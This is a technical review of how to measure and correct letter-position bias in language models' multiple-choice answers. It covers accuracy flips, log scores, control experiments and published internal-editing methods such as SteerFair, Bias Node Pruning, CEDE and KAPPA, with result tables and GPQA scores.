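A change in accuracy shows only the difference between how many answers an edit corrects and how many it breaks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted both when comparing language models with their compressed versions. Accuracy mostly differed by no more than 2%, but often at least 5% of the answers had changed. The paper calls these changes "flips", but they are changes between two models, while the flip rate measures changes within one model when the answer options are reordered. Compressed models with many changed answers also did significantly worse in open-ended dialogue, so a model can be damaged even if its accuracy stays the same.

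On a four-option question, changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer at random corrects it only a third of the time. If an edit changes 60 answers without regard to content, and 15 of them had been correct, it breaks those 15 and repairs, on average, 15 of the other 45. Accuracy stays the same because the model had been right on a quarter of the changed questions, the rate expected from guessing. If it had been right more often, the same edit would lower accuracy.

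These counts can still mislead when the answer key is unbalanced. In the 200-question test with A correct on 10% of the unknown questions, blind guessing repairs 27 answers on average and breaks 9. With a balanced key and hidden partial knowledge, the edit might repair 36 and break 18. Both gains are 18 questions, but blind guessing has the better ratio of repairs to breakages even though its gain reflects no knowledge. The counts must therefore also come from balanced orderings.

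Raw counts help when a test set is small. *PageRecall* asked its 50 questions in three orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92. That is only four more correct answers, and the paper notes that its sample is small. The number of D answers fell only from 22 to 20, so the vote removed little of the apparent preference for D.

### Accuracy by correct letter

The four accuracies from the answer-moving test also help tell better answers from moved probability. In the 200-question example, the biased model scores 100% when the correct answers are all under A and 40% when they are all under B, C or D, for an average of 55%. If the edit only replaces the bias with blind guessing, all four accuracies become 55%. If it reveals the model's partial knowledge, all four become 64%. The placement range falls from 60 points to zero in both cases, so only the level of the accuracies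 shows which edit was useful.

Many evaluations report only how much accuracy varies across the answer letters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed directions for the position of the selected answer from reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. On a multiple-choice version of a mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in one model, DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 in a small Skywork model. These figures don't show whether the edit made the models more accurate overall.

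How often the model picks each letter is even less informative about accuracy. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, measures how many answers would have to change for a model's letter counts to match the answer key's. It notes that a model can match them perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

A lower skew doesn't guarantee a smaller placement range either. Suppose a model chooses the first option in two rotations and the second in the other two, and its answers fall only on A and C. If the first option is correct, the model is right only when that option is labeled A or C. If a third option is correct, the model is always wrong, so the letter makes no difference to accuracy. The skew is the same in both cases. PriDe lowered the skew but widened the placement range in 6% of the model and benchmark pairings that Ok and colleagues compared.

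### Probability on the correct content

The measures so far use only the model's top choice. An edit could also move probability towards the right option without quite changing the answer. The log score captures this by averaging the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct content:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \ln p_q(\text{correct content})$$

A higher (less negative) score is better, and a confident wrong answer lowers the score a lot. However, an edit can raise the score just by making the model less confident. In the earlier example, the letter probabilities were 0.449, 0.301, 0.150 and 0.100. If the model knows nothing about the question, so that each option is equally likely to be correct, the expected log score is −1.55. Mean subtraction raises it to −1.41 by making the probabilities more even. Full projection raises it to −1.39, even though it leaves the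 four letters tied.

A fair comparison therefore lets the unedited model become less confident too. Dividing all its letter logits by a single constant does this without changing the ranking of the options, so it adds no information about which is correct. The constant is chosen on separate questions to give the best log score. If the edited model, with its own constant fitted in the same way, still scores higher in balanced orderings, the edit has improved how probability is shared among the options.

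As with accuracy, this improvement may come only from removing a letter preference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) removes such a preference from the scoring by adding up the log-probability of each option's letter over four rotations and choosing the option with the highest total. A preference that stays the same in every rotation adds the same amount to each option's total, so it cancels. Converting these totals back into probabilities, again with a fitted constant, gives a log score for the unedited model without its fixed letter preference. An edit that beats this score has done more than remove a constant bias.

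Measures of consistency can reward lower confidence in the same way. Guda and colleagues proposed the permutation bias metric, which is the variance of each option's probability over all orderings, averaged over the options. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 in every ordering gets a perfect score of zero. They noticed this when they used the metric to train models, and added a second term to discourage it. If full projection were evaluated with this metric alone, it could get a perfect score even if it had removed all information about the answer.

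Whether a method appears to reduce bias can depend on the measure. In the same experiments, with three small models on four datasets, PriDe lowered the spread of recall across letters by an average of 24% but nearly tripled the permutation bias metric. It raised accuracy in the original order by an average of 42% relative to the starting values but hardly changed the variation in accuracy between orders. The effect on accuracy in the original order also differed widely from the average in some cases. For Phi-2, one of the three models, PriDe slightly lowered accuracy on at least three of the four datasets.

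Finally, most evaluations rescale the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1, which hides any loss of probability to other tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that the total probability of the four letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 in one model, and that the most likely next tokens became the openings of ordinary sentences. The model's letter scores then compared answers it was unlikely to give. An edit at the answer position could have a similar effect, so evaluations should check the total probability of the letters before and after the edit.

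### Control arms

Even with balanced orderings, a gain in accuracy may have little to do with letter bias. Any disturbance of the hidden state changes the model's answer to some questions where the top options were nearly tied, and with enough combinations of layer and strength to choose from, one will probably raise accuracy. Control arms repeat the experiment with one component changed to test whether the gain depends on it.

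A random direction is the simplest control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, drew random vectors from a normal distribution and scaled them to unit length. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two such directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. In that study, the random vectors' cosines with the tested direction were within about 0.02 of zero, and the vectors caused no clear change in how often the model abstained.

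For mean subtraction, the random vector should have the same length as $UU^\top m$. For full projection, the part removed along random directions should be scaled up to match the size of the part removed along the letter directions. Both comparisons need more than one random draw. Khan and colleagues compared rounding the weights to 4 bits with adding random noise of the same strength. They measured how far the smaller model's letter choices were from an even spread, where 0 is perfectly even. Rounding gave 0.53, but two draws of the noise gave 0.15 and 0.37, so the researchers could not tell whether rounding had any effect beyond that of random noise.

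In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added directions for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user, to four models, and compared them with random vectors of equal length and two stricter controls. The first control was a direction computed from the same examples after shuffling the labels for which ones showed the behaviour. The second was a direction that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real one did. The real directions had much larger effects than all three controls. Letter directions can be tested the same way, against a direction computed by shuffling the letter labels before averaging the hidden states, and against one that changes the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount.

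Raj also fixed each layer and strength before the final test. On new questions, an edit passed only if it still changed behaviour in the intended direction and accuracy on each of three benchmarks fell by no more than a set limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of one point, 37.5% of the edits passed, rising to 72.7% with a limit of three points. The changes in behaviour usually carried over to new questions, so the failures came mostly from lost accuracy. An edit that reliably reduces letter bias could also fail because it lowers accuracy.

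The most specific control for letter bias keeps the size of each correction but assigns it to the wrong letter. Ok and colleagues did this with PriDe by shuffling its estimated prior across the letters. The correct prior lowered the positional skew by about 36% and raised accuracy by 0.47 points, while shuffled priors raised the skew by about 34% and lowered accuracy by 0.58 points. The gain depended on matching each correction to its letter, not just on evening out the probabilities. The correct prior at half strength still raised accuracy by 0.40 points.

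The same control works for mean subtraction. Let $\delta_j = d_j \cdot m$ be the offset for letter $j$, and let $\delta_\sigma$ be the list of the four offsets after shuffling them among the letters. If the rows of the matrix $D$ are the vectors $d_A$ to $d_D$, and $D^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, then the vector to subtract is

$$v_\sigma = D^{+}\delta_\sigma$$

The shuffled vector lies in the letter subspace and subtracts the shuffled offset from each letter. Without shuffling, the formula gives $UU^\top m$. Four letters allow 23 shuffles other than the original order, and averaging over all of them avoids relying on a lucky one. Some shuffled vectors will be longer than the original, so the random arm is still needed to control for length.

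The last control is an output correction fitted on the same questions as the edit. The edit is worth using only if it beats this correction. Both methods should use the same number of runs, and any choice of strength should follow the same procedure, so that neither benefits from a wider search.

### Removing an answer already known to be false

Davide and Collovà's experiment on Minerva-7B, which removed the direction of a false answer, shows how much controls can add. They placed falsehoods in 125 prompts, for example by asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. They then used the 25 prompts on which the model accepted the falsehood even though the true answer was still readable in its hidden states. On these, they removed one direction at every token in the later layers and let the model answer again.

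| Direction removed | Outputs changed (of 25) | Answers corrected (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer | 22 | 11 |
| A random vector of equal length | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| The true answer | 12 | 0 |
| A probe for true and false premises | 3 | 0 |

The random vector changed seven outputs and corrected none, so it is unlikely that any disturbance would sometimes make the model drop the falsehood. Two people judged the outputs for the false answer and the random vector without knowing which was which. For the false answer, they agreed in 84% of cases on whether an answer had been corrected. Removing the false answer's direction also made three answers worse.

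Davide and Collovà regard the true-answer arm as proof that the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. The arm is less convincing than that, because it changed 12 outputs rather than 22, and because we would expect removing the direction of the true answer to stop the model from giving that answer. An unrelated direction, scaled up until it changed about 22 outputs, would have been a better match. The lens also turned out to be unnecessary for the edit. By an automatic check, directions taken straight from the output matrix restored the true answer in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens.

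A more important limit is that the experimenters already knew which answer was false. This was reasonable for testing whether the falsehood was suppressing a true answer. But the same edit can't legitimately improve a benchmark score, because choosing the direction to remove requires the answer key. On a four-option question, ruling out one option known to be wrong raises a blind guesser's accuracy from 25% to 33%. An edit for letter bias avoids this problem only if it removes the same letter directions on every question and its settings don't depend on the test answers.

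The model had also answered all 25 prompts wrong, so the edit had no correct answers to break. Testing only on such questions can make even blind guessing look useful. In the 200-question test with a balanced key, the biased model gets 90 of the 120 unknown questions wrong. Guessing again on just those 90 would correct 22 or 23 and break none, but guessing again on all 120 has an expected gain of zero. An evaluation of a letter-bias edit therefore has to include the questions that the model already answered correctly.

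## What published interventions on model internals achieved

The five published methods below edit a model's attention heads, weights or hidden states to reduce letter bias or raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The edited models are mostly small open ones from 2023 and 2024. None of the methods is the plain mean subtraction described earlier, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

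### Subtracting a fixed vector from attention heads

SteerFair, the forced-letter method from *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, comes closest to mean subtraction. To unlabelled questions in rotated orders, it appends the option under a fixed letter, such as A. For each attention head, it then takes the first principal component of the outputs at the last token, separately for each letter, makes the resulting directions perpendicular and averages them into one vector $\tilde v$. When the model answers a new question, SteerFair changes the head's output $a$ at the last token to

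$$a' = a - \alpha\,\tilde v$$

and rescales the result to the original length. The strength $\alpha$ and the number of edited heads come from a search on validation questions. Finding the directions therefore requires no answer key, but tuning the edit does.

$\tilde v$ may not encode letter identity. All the outputs in one group share a letter, so most of the variation within the group comes from the questions and the option texts. If the analysis first subtracts the group's mean, as principal component analysis normally does, it also removes whatever the letter contributes to every output. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the published formulas don't fix it. The directions also come from a different token than the one where the edit first acts.

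The experiments used LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP, three models that answer questions about images. ScienceQA contains school science questions with two to five options, and the correct answer appeared at each letter in turn. In VGR, the models judged whether a caption fits an image, and the prompt offered the answers as either "yes/no" or "no/yes". The standard deviation in the table measures how much accuracy varied across these arrangements.

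| Model and test | Mean accuracy, unedited (%) | Mean accuracy, SteerFair (%) | Standard deviation, unedited (points) | Standard deviation, SteerFair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 64.28 | 65.46 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| IDEFICS, ScienceQA | 58.99 | 58.70 | 18.1 | 15.2 |
| InstructBLIP, ScienceQA | 56.32 | 56.92 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| LLaVA, VGR | 71.04 | 71.46 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| IDEFICS, VGR | 52.59 | 52.07 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
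| InstructBLIP, VGR | 51.38 | 50.31 | 24.2 | 0.6 |

On average, the spread fell from about 16 points to about 6, while accuracy rose by only 0.05 points. A third test, MME, which has its own scoring scale, gave a similar result.

SteerFair's mean accuracy is about 2 points higher than that of Inference-Time Intervention, a supervised method that also steers attention heads and used 100 labels. Almost all of this lead exists because Inference-Time Intervention made the models 2 points less accurate than they were without any edit. SteerFair's abstract reports a much larger average lead of 10.86 accuracy points, but that figure is the average difference between the two methods' standard deviations.

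If the edit replaced a letter preference with blind guessing, the spread would also shrink without changing mean accuracy. InstructBLIP's result on VGR is an extreme case. Half of the VGR questions have "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50% with no spread. The edited model scored 50.31% with a spread of 0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from that. LLaVA's 1.2-point gain on ScienceQA is the strongest evidence of improvement, but its spread was already small before the edit.

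Without tuning, the edit did more harm. With $\alpha = 1$ and every head edited, LLaVA lost 2.3 points on ScienceQA and 4.0 on VGR. Directions from another dataset gave mixed results. Directions from MME raised LLaVA's accuracy on VGR to 73.19% and cut its spread to 1.5 points, a better result than VGR's own directions gave, but directions from VGR lowered InstructBLIP's MME score from 1,176 to 844. The main experiments also didn't compare the edit with a random vector of equal length, so they don't establish that the choice of direction caused the smaller spread.

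SteerFair had less effect on questions with more options, and the paper suggests that averaging the directions may be the cause. An average of $m$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the edit to each head weakens as options are added. The edit also pushes equally along every letter's direction, even though a real letter bias favours some letters over others.

### Pruning the output matrix

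*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (2024) edits the model's weights instead. Choi, Xu and colleagues first looked for the layers where the bias is largest. For each of 32 questions, they shuffled the options and used an answer key to separate the orderings the model got wrong from those it got right. Their bias vector, $b$, is the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups.

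In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this vector was longest in the final layers, so Choi and colleagues concluded that the bias is most prominent there. Length alone is weak evidence for that, because hidden states and the differences between them generally grow as each layer adds to the states. The vector may also encode other things that distinguish wrong answers from right ones, such as the model's uncertainty.

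Their method, Bias Node Pruning, looks for coordinates of the final hidden state through which $b$ has a large effect on the logits. If $w_{t,i}$ is entry $i$ in the output matrix's row for token $t$, the score of coordinate $i$ is

$$s_i = b_i \sum_t w_{t,i}$$

The method sets the entries for the highest-scoring coordinates to zero in every row of the matrix, so these coordinates of the final state no longer affect the model's output. Choi and colleagues pruned 32 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3 and Mistral 7B, and 128 in Bloomz 7B.

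The sum in this formula runs over the whole vocabulary, not just the option letters. A coordinate can therefore score highly because it raises all logits together, which doesn't change the answer. With $K$ as the set of pruned coordinates, the gap between two letters changes by

$$\Delta(z_A - z_B) = -\sum_{i \in K} (w_{A,i} - w_{B,i})\,h_i$$

If the pruned coordinates have nearly the same values on every question, pruning removes a constant offset, which amounts to a form of prior correction. If the values vary, pruning also removes information about the question.

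Choi and colleagues combined pruning with Auxiliary Option Injection, which adds an "I don't know" option to the prompt and then picks the most probable of the original options. They tested both methods on ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions), MMLU-Redux (a corrected part of MMLU) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives average accuracy over the three. The last column shows the unedited model's accuracy when it wrote an answer and a program matched the text to the most similar option.

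| Model | Unedited (%) | Pruning (%) | Added option (%) | Both (%) | Unedited, written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.2 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.5 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 52.4 |

Pruning alone added 1.7 points on average, and the extra option alone added 4.0. Pruning added only another 1.0 when combined with the extra option. The largest gain was Llama-3's on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rose from 52.3% to 65.3% with both methods. Pruning alone reached 56.7%, and the extra option alone reached 60.7%. The paper's figure of 24.9% for the combined gain is a relative increase.

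The last column suggests that Llama-3's problem lay partly in how the researchers read its answers. On all three datasets, the unedited model was more accurate when it wrote its answer than when it chose a letter and both methods corrected that choice. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy with written answers also depended far less on which letter was correct. The standard deviation across letters was 9% of the mean, compared with 56% for the unedited letter choice and 26% after both corrections.

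One possible cause is the scoring rule. Choi and colleagues added the logits of "A" and " A" to get one score per letter. Adding logits multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, so the form of a letter that the model would almost never write counts as much as the form it would write. This rule may have produced some of the bias that pruning removed. The same explanation doesn't fit the other two models, which did worse with written answers.

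Having the model write out its reasoning before answering also shrank the benefit. Both methods together then raised Llama-3's accuracy by 3.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.2 on MMLU-Redux and 0.6 on CommonsenseQA.

The extra option may work for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Llama-3 tended to choose D, the last of four options. If "I don't know" is listed after D, a model that favors the last position can favor it instead, and the method then discards that option. This can't fully explain the gains, because Bloomz preferred A and also improved. The wording of the extra option also matters. When it was "I know the answer", Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 46.4% to 9.7%.

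Choi and colleagues measured bias by how evenly accuracy was spread across the answer letters and how closely the model's letter counts matched the answer key's. With pruning, Llama-3 and Bloomz mostly improved on both measures, while Mistral hardly changed. Neither measure requires reordering the options, so the main results don't show whether answers became more stable under reordering. If the answer key is roughly balanced, the accuracy gains are unlikely to come from blind guessing alone. Pruning probably revealed some knowledge in Llama-3 and Bloomz, but averaging predictions over different option orders might have revealed it too.

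A bias vector from one dataset often worked on another. On CommonsenseQA, the vector from ARC-Challenge reduced by 36% the mismatch between how often the model chose each letter and how often that letter was correct, compared with 22% for CommonsenseQA's own vector. The model may have a general letter preference, or pruning these coordinates may help regardless of which questions the vector came from. Pruning random coordinates would help separate these explanations, but the main experiments do not include that control.

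### Amplifying what attention heads add for each question

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) tested how option labels affect accuracy by replacing A–D with i–iv, 1–4 or x1–x4 while keeping the questions and the order of the options the same. For example, on RACE-Middle, a set of reading exams, Mistral 7B answered 80.4% of the questions correctly with A–D and 54.5% with Roman numerals.

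Researchers looked for the attention heads involved in answering by replacing one head's output at a time with its output on the same question with different option labels, then measuring the change in the correct answer's logit. In Llama 2 7B, only a few heads had a clear effect, mostly in layers 15 to 25 of 32. The two with the strongest effect attended mainly to the option labels, much like the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla.

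Their method, CEDE, edits the 32 heads with the largest effects. It takes each head's average output $\bar v$ over 1,000 questions with all four kinds of label, and treats this average as the bias. It then moves the output $v$ away from the average:

$$v' = v + \alpha e\,(v - \bar v)$$

Here $e$ is a weight based on the head's measured effect, and $\alpha$ is 20. The same formula can be written as

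$$v' = \bar v + (1 + \alpha e)(v - \bar v)$$

This form shows that CEDE keeps the average instead of subtracting it, and amplifies what the head adds for the particular question. The weights average 1 over the 32 heads, so applying the formula as published amplifies that addition 21-fold on average.

Amplification can still change answers. In the earlier example, A led B by 0.4 logits on a question where its average lead was 0.5, so the question-specific part of the gap was 0.1 logits in B's favour. Amplifying that part more than fivefold at the output would put B ahead. With very strong amplification, the ranking matches the one from mean subtraction. The effect is harder to predict in the middle of a network, where Yang and colleagues found that $\alpha = 100$ made the model output noise.

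The CEDE experiments used only Llama 2 7B. The controls replaced the outputs of the same heads with zeros or with their averages. The table gives accuracy averaged over MMLU and two RACE sets.

| Labels | Unedited (%) | Heads set to zero (%) | Heads set to average (%) | CEDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 41.0 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| i–iv | 26.2 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| 1–4 | 35.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 36.7 |
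| x1–x4 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 |

Most of CEDE's benefit came with Roman numerals, where the unedited model scored barely above chance. The model evidently had knowledge that it failed to express with these labels, which fits its higher accuracy with the other three sets. But simply setting the heads' output to zero recovered 7.1 of the 9.7 points, almost three quarters of the gain.

With ordinary letters, CEDE gained 1.6 points, while both controls lowered accuracy. This result is the better evidence for amplification because it shows that the question-specific part of these heads' output helps the model answer. It also makes it less likely that the heads are mainly a source of bias, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Weighting the heads by their effects gave larger gains than using the same strength for all of them.

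CEDE also cut the average gap between the best and worst labels from 17.0 to 8.6 points. But the published tests change only the labels and keep the options in the same order, so a model could do better on them by becoming less sensitive to Roman numerals and still prefer the first option under every kind of label.

### When the edit brings in the correct answer

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, made an early attempt to edit letter bias out of GPT-2, a family of small models that often answers A. They looked inside the small networks that follow attention in each layer. Such a network adds up fixed vectors, called value vectors, each multiplied by an amount that depends on the input. Some of these vectors strongly favoured tokens such as "A" and "An". Li and Gao changed a value vector $v$ of this kind to

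$$v' = v - w_A + 8\,w_y$$

where $w_y$ is the output-matrix row for the correct letter, which was never A in their tests. After the edit, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on ARC-Challenge questions that it had previously answered with A. A model with 124 million parameters does not know the answers to all these questions. The edit gave it the correct letters, so the score shows only that changing one vector can control which letter the model picks. The experiment is better evidence of where a preference for A can be stored than of any gain in accuracy.

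*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) presents KAPPA, which edits the hidden state using a prediction of the correct answer. KAPPA trains two linear probes on the hidden state at the answer position. A knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and a prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. When the two disagree on a new question, KAPPA changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe gives the knowledge probe's answer.

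Suppose the prediction probe gives A and B logits of 2.0 and 1.0, so the model is about to answer A. The knowledge probe gives them 0.5 and 1.5, which favours B. KAPPA then has to lower the prediction probe's logit for A by 1.5 and raise its logit for B by 0.5. Many changes to the state would do this, and KAPPA picks the smallest. With $W_p$ and $W_k$ as the probes' weights (one column per option) and $c_p$ and $c_k$ as their constant terms, the new state is

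$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}\left[(W_k^\top h + c_k) - (W_p^\top h + c_p)\right]$$

The square brackets contain the required changes in the logits, here −1.5 and +0.5. Multiplying by $W_p$ turns them into a change in the hidden state, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap between the options' weight vectors. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the prediction probe's directions stays the same.

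Besides matching the two probes, Park and colleagues multiply the knowledge probe's logits by 30 when editing one layer and by 10 when editing several, which gives the probe's highest-scoring option a wide lead over the others. They apply the edit at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then writes.

The directions of KAPPA's prediction probe are a version of the letter subspace, estimated from the letters the model chose. KAPPA overwrites this subspace with the answer of a classifier trained on the benchmark's answer key, which is very different from removing or shifting it.

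One should therefore compare the edited model with both the knowledge probe and the unedited model. The table gives results for edits to three layers. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), two parts of BBH (varied reasoning tasks), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and two parts of BBQ (social stereotypes).

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, unedited (%) | With KAPPA (%) | Probe alone (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, unedited (%) | With KAPPA (%) | Probe alone (%) |
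|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| BBH, language | 61.1 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.9 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | 83.9 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 72.3 | 89.1 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 |

KAPPA raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points in Qwen and 7.9 in Llama. But the probe alone was always more accurate, with average gains of 7.2 and 12.1 points. Anyone who only wanted correct answers could use the probe and ignore the model's own choice. InnerThoughts does something similar, using a separate predictor that takes hidden states as input.

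The shortfall in Qwen may occur because the prediction probe reads the choice from directions that have little influence on later layers. Later attention could also restore the original answer. Editing six layers instead of three raised Qwen's TruthfulQA score to 64.1%, still 16 points below the probe's. In Llama, the same change lowered the score from 73.5% to 65.5%.

A simpler edit, contrastive activation addition, adds the same vector to the hidden states on every question. The vector is the average difference between hidden states after correct and incorrect answers, so this method also requires an answer key. On average, it gained 0.6 points in Qwen and 2.3 in Llama. KAPPA's advantage is consistent with its design, since a fixed vector can't favor different letters on different questions. KAPPA was also applied at a much higher strength than the fixed vector, whose strength stayed at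 1.

The accuracy gains do not come only from shifting probability between letters, because Park and colleagues showed the models each question in several orders so that every option letter was correct equally often. Before training the probes, they also tried 32 prompt formats for each model and dataset and kept the one that spread answers most evenly across the letters. These steps strengthen the evidence on accuracy, but they had already reduced letter bias before the researchers applied KAPPA, so the experiment hardly tests whether the edit removes that bias.

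It is less clear whether the probe finds knowledge the model already has. The probes trained on 2,208 to 8,960 prompts from each of these datasets and could have learned patterns in how the questions were worded. For example, many BBQ questions give too little information to identify a person, so the correct answer is "undetermined". On these datasets, Qwen chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. A probe can learn to choose it more often without any new information about the people in the question.

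KAPPA and the probe improved accuracy little on questions that mainly require factual knowledge. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, Qwen scored 65.2% unedited, 65.5% with KAPPA and 65.4% with the probe alone. If models often encoded the correct fact but failed to pick its letter, the gap between the unedited score and the other two should have been larger on these questions. Park and colleagues' prompt format may have already narrowed that gap.

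Transfer to other datasets is a stricter test because one dataset's regularities should not help much on another. Park and colleagues found only limited transfer in Llama, mostly between similar tasks. For example, applying the TruthfulQA probes to BBQ's age questions raised agreement between the model's answers and the knowledge probe's by 5.7 points. They also report in their conference slides that KAPPA transfers to other option labels and to different numbers of options, which suggests that its directions partly encode an option's place in the list. KAPPA still improved on the unedited model when trained on a tenth of the data.

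According to the slides, the model's errors come from the angle between the two probes' subspaces, which is close to 90 degrees in the later layers. But two random subspaces would be about 88.7 degrees apart, so such a wide angle is not unusual. Across eight benchmarks, misalignment between the subspaces had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the gap in accuracy. Some correlation would arise even if the angle did not cause the errors. When a model answers most questions correctly, its chosen letters mostly match the correct ones, so both probes are trained on almost the same labels and should end up more alike.

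Park and colleagues also applied KAPPA while Qwen wrote answers to questions that had no answer options. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ's age questions and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. What the edit does here is unclear, because the probes' outputs stand for answer options and these prompts contain none.

### Comparing the methods

The accuracy changes in this table are averages over the results described above. For KAPPA, they refer to edits in three layers.

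| Method | What changes | Use of an answer key | Change in accuracy (points) | Sensitivity to order or labels | Controls and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerFair | Attention-head outputs, by a fixed vector | For tuning only | +0.05 | Spread across arrangements fell from about 16 to 6 points | Supervised steering, no tuning, directions from another dataset |
| Bias Node Pruning | 32 or 128 coordinates of the output matrix | To estimate the bias vector | +1.7 alone, +1.0 after adding an option | More even letter counts, no reordering in the main results | Different numbers of coordinates, vectors from other datasets |
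| Auxiliary Option Injection | The prompt only | None | +4.0 | More even letter counts, no reordering in the main results | Other wordings of the option |
| CEDE | 32 attention heads | To rank the heads | +1.6 with A–D, +9.7 with i–iv | Gap between labels fell from 17.0 to 8.6 points, order not tested | Heads set to zero or to their average, equal weights |
| GPT-2 value-vector edit | One vector in one layer | The correct letter is part of the edit | Not meaningful | Not measured | Effect on two other tasks |
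| KAPPA | Hidden states in one to six layers | To train the knowledge probe | +1.4 in Qwen, +7.9 in Llama | Several orders used, flip rate not reported | Probe alone, a fixed vector, other datasets |

The edits with the least access to correct answers changed accuracy only slightly under ordinary letters, and the largest credible gains came from a classifier trained on thousands of labelled prompts. The main experiments on these methods also leave out prior correction. SteerFair reduced the spread and left accuracy almost unchanged, which resembles what Ok and colleagues found for PriDe. Without a test of both corrections on the same questions, SteerFair's access to the model's internals has no demonstrated advantage.

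## Results on graduate-level questions

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts in these fields wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later judged flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and after spending an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

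Most model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers' accuracy on Diamond is therefore 100%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracy for Diamond, but those figures are for the full set. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert baseline of 69.7%.

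GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out. In December 2025, the Institute's page listed 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT-5.1 run took 2 minutes and the Gemini run took 70, so part of the gap between their scores may come from how much each model reasoned before answering. OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI compares such developer-reported figures with scores from its own controlled runs.

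A model that scores 96% gets about 8 questions wrong, so even correcting all of them would add only 4 points. Outside researchers can't edit a closed model's hidden states. When a model writes out its reasoning first, an edit at the answer position affects the letter only indirectly. Letter edits therefore matter mainly for open-weight models when they answer without written reasoning.

The gain from removing letter bias depends on the model's knowledge. Choi and colleagues found that letter choices were more uneven on questions that models got wrong. Small models get most GPQA questions wrong, so they may have strong letter bias there but little of the knowledge needed to answer correctly. As a rough guide, the probes that Park and colleagues trained barely outscored the models on science and medical questions, but beat them by 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning questions. GPQA requires both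 knowledge and reasoning, so a gain of a few points seems a reasonable guess for a model with little letter bias, though a strongly biased model could gain more.

### No direct test so far

No known published test removes only the letter subspace and reports accuracy on GPQA or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Results for four letters may not carry over to MMLU-Pro, because ten letters can differ along nine directions and it takes ten rotations to put every option under every letter.

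The main results for the five published methods all come from other benchmarks, mostly easier ones. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which reduces letter bias through further training, compares its method with UniBias, another method that edits the model's internals. UniBias switches off whole attention heads and value vectors that seem biased, so it doesn't isolate the letter directions either.

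Researchers have used GPQA Diamond to test other edits to hidden states. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steers models along directions that supposedly represent reasoning, and scores the answers they give after writing out their reasoning. It treats the results as supplementary, because a change in accuracy doesn't show that a direction is related to reasoning.

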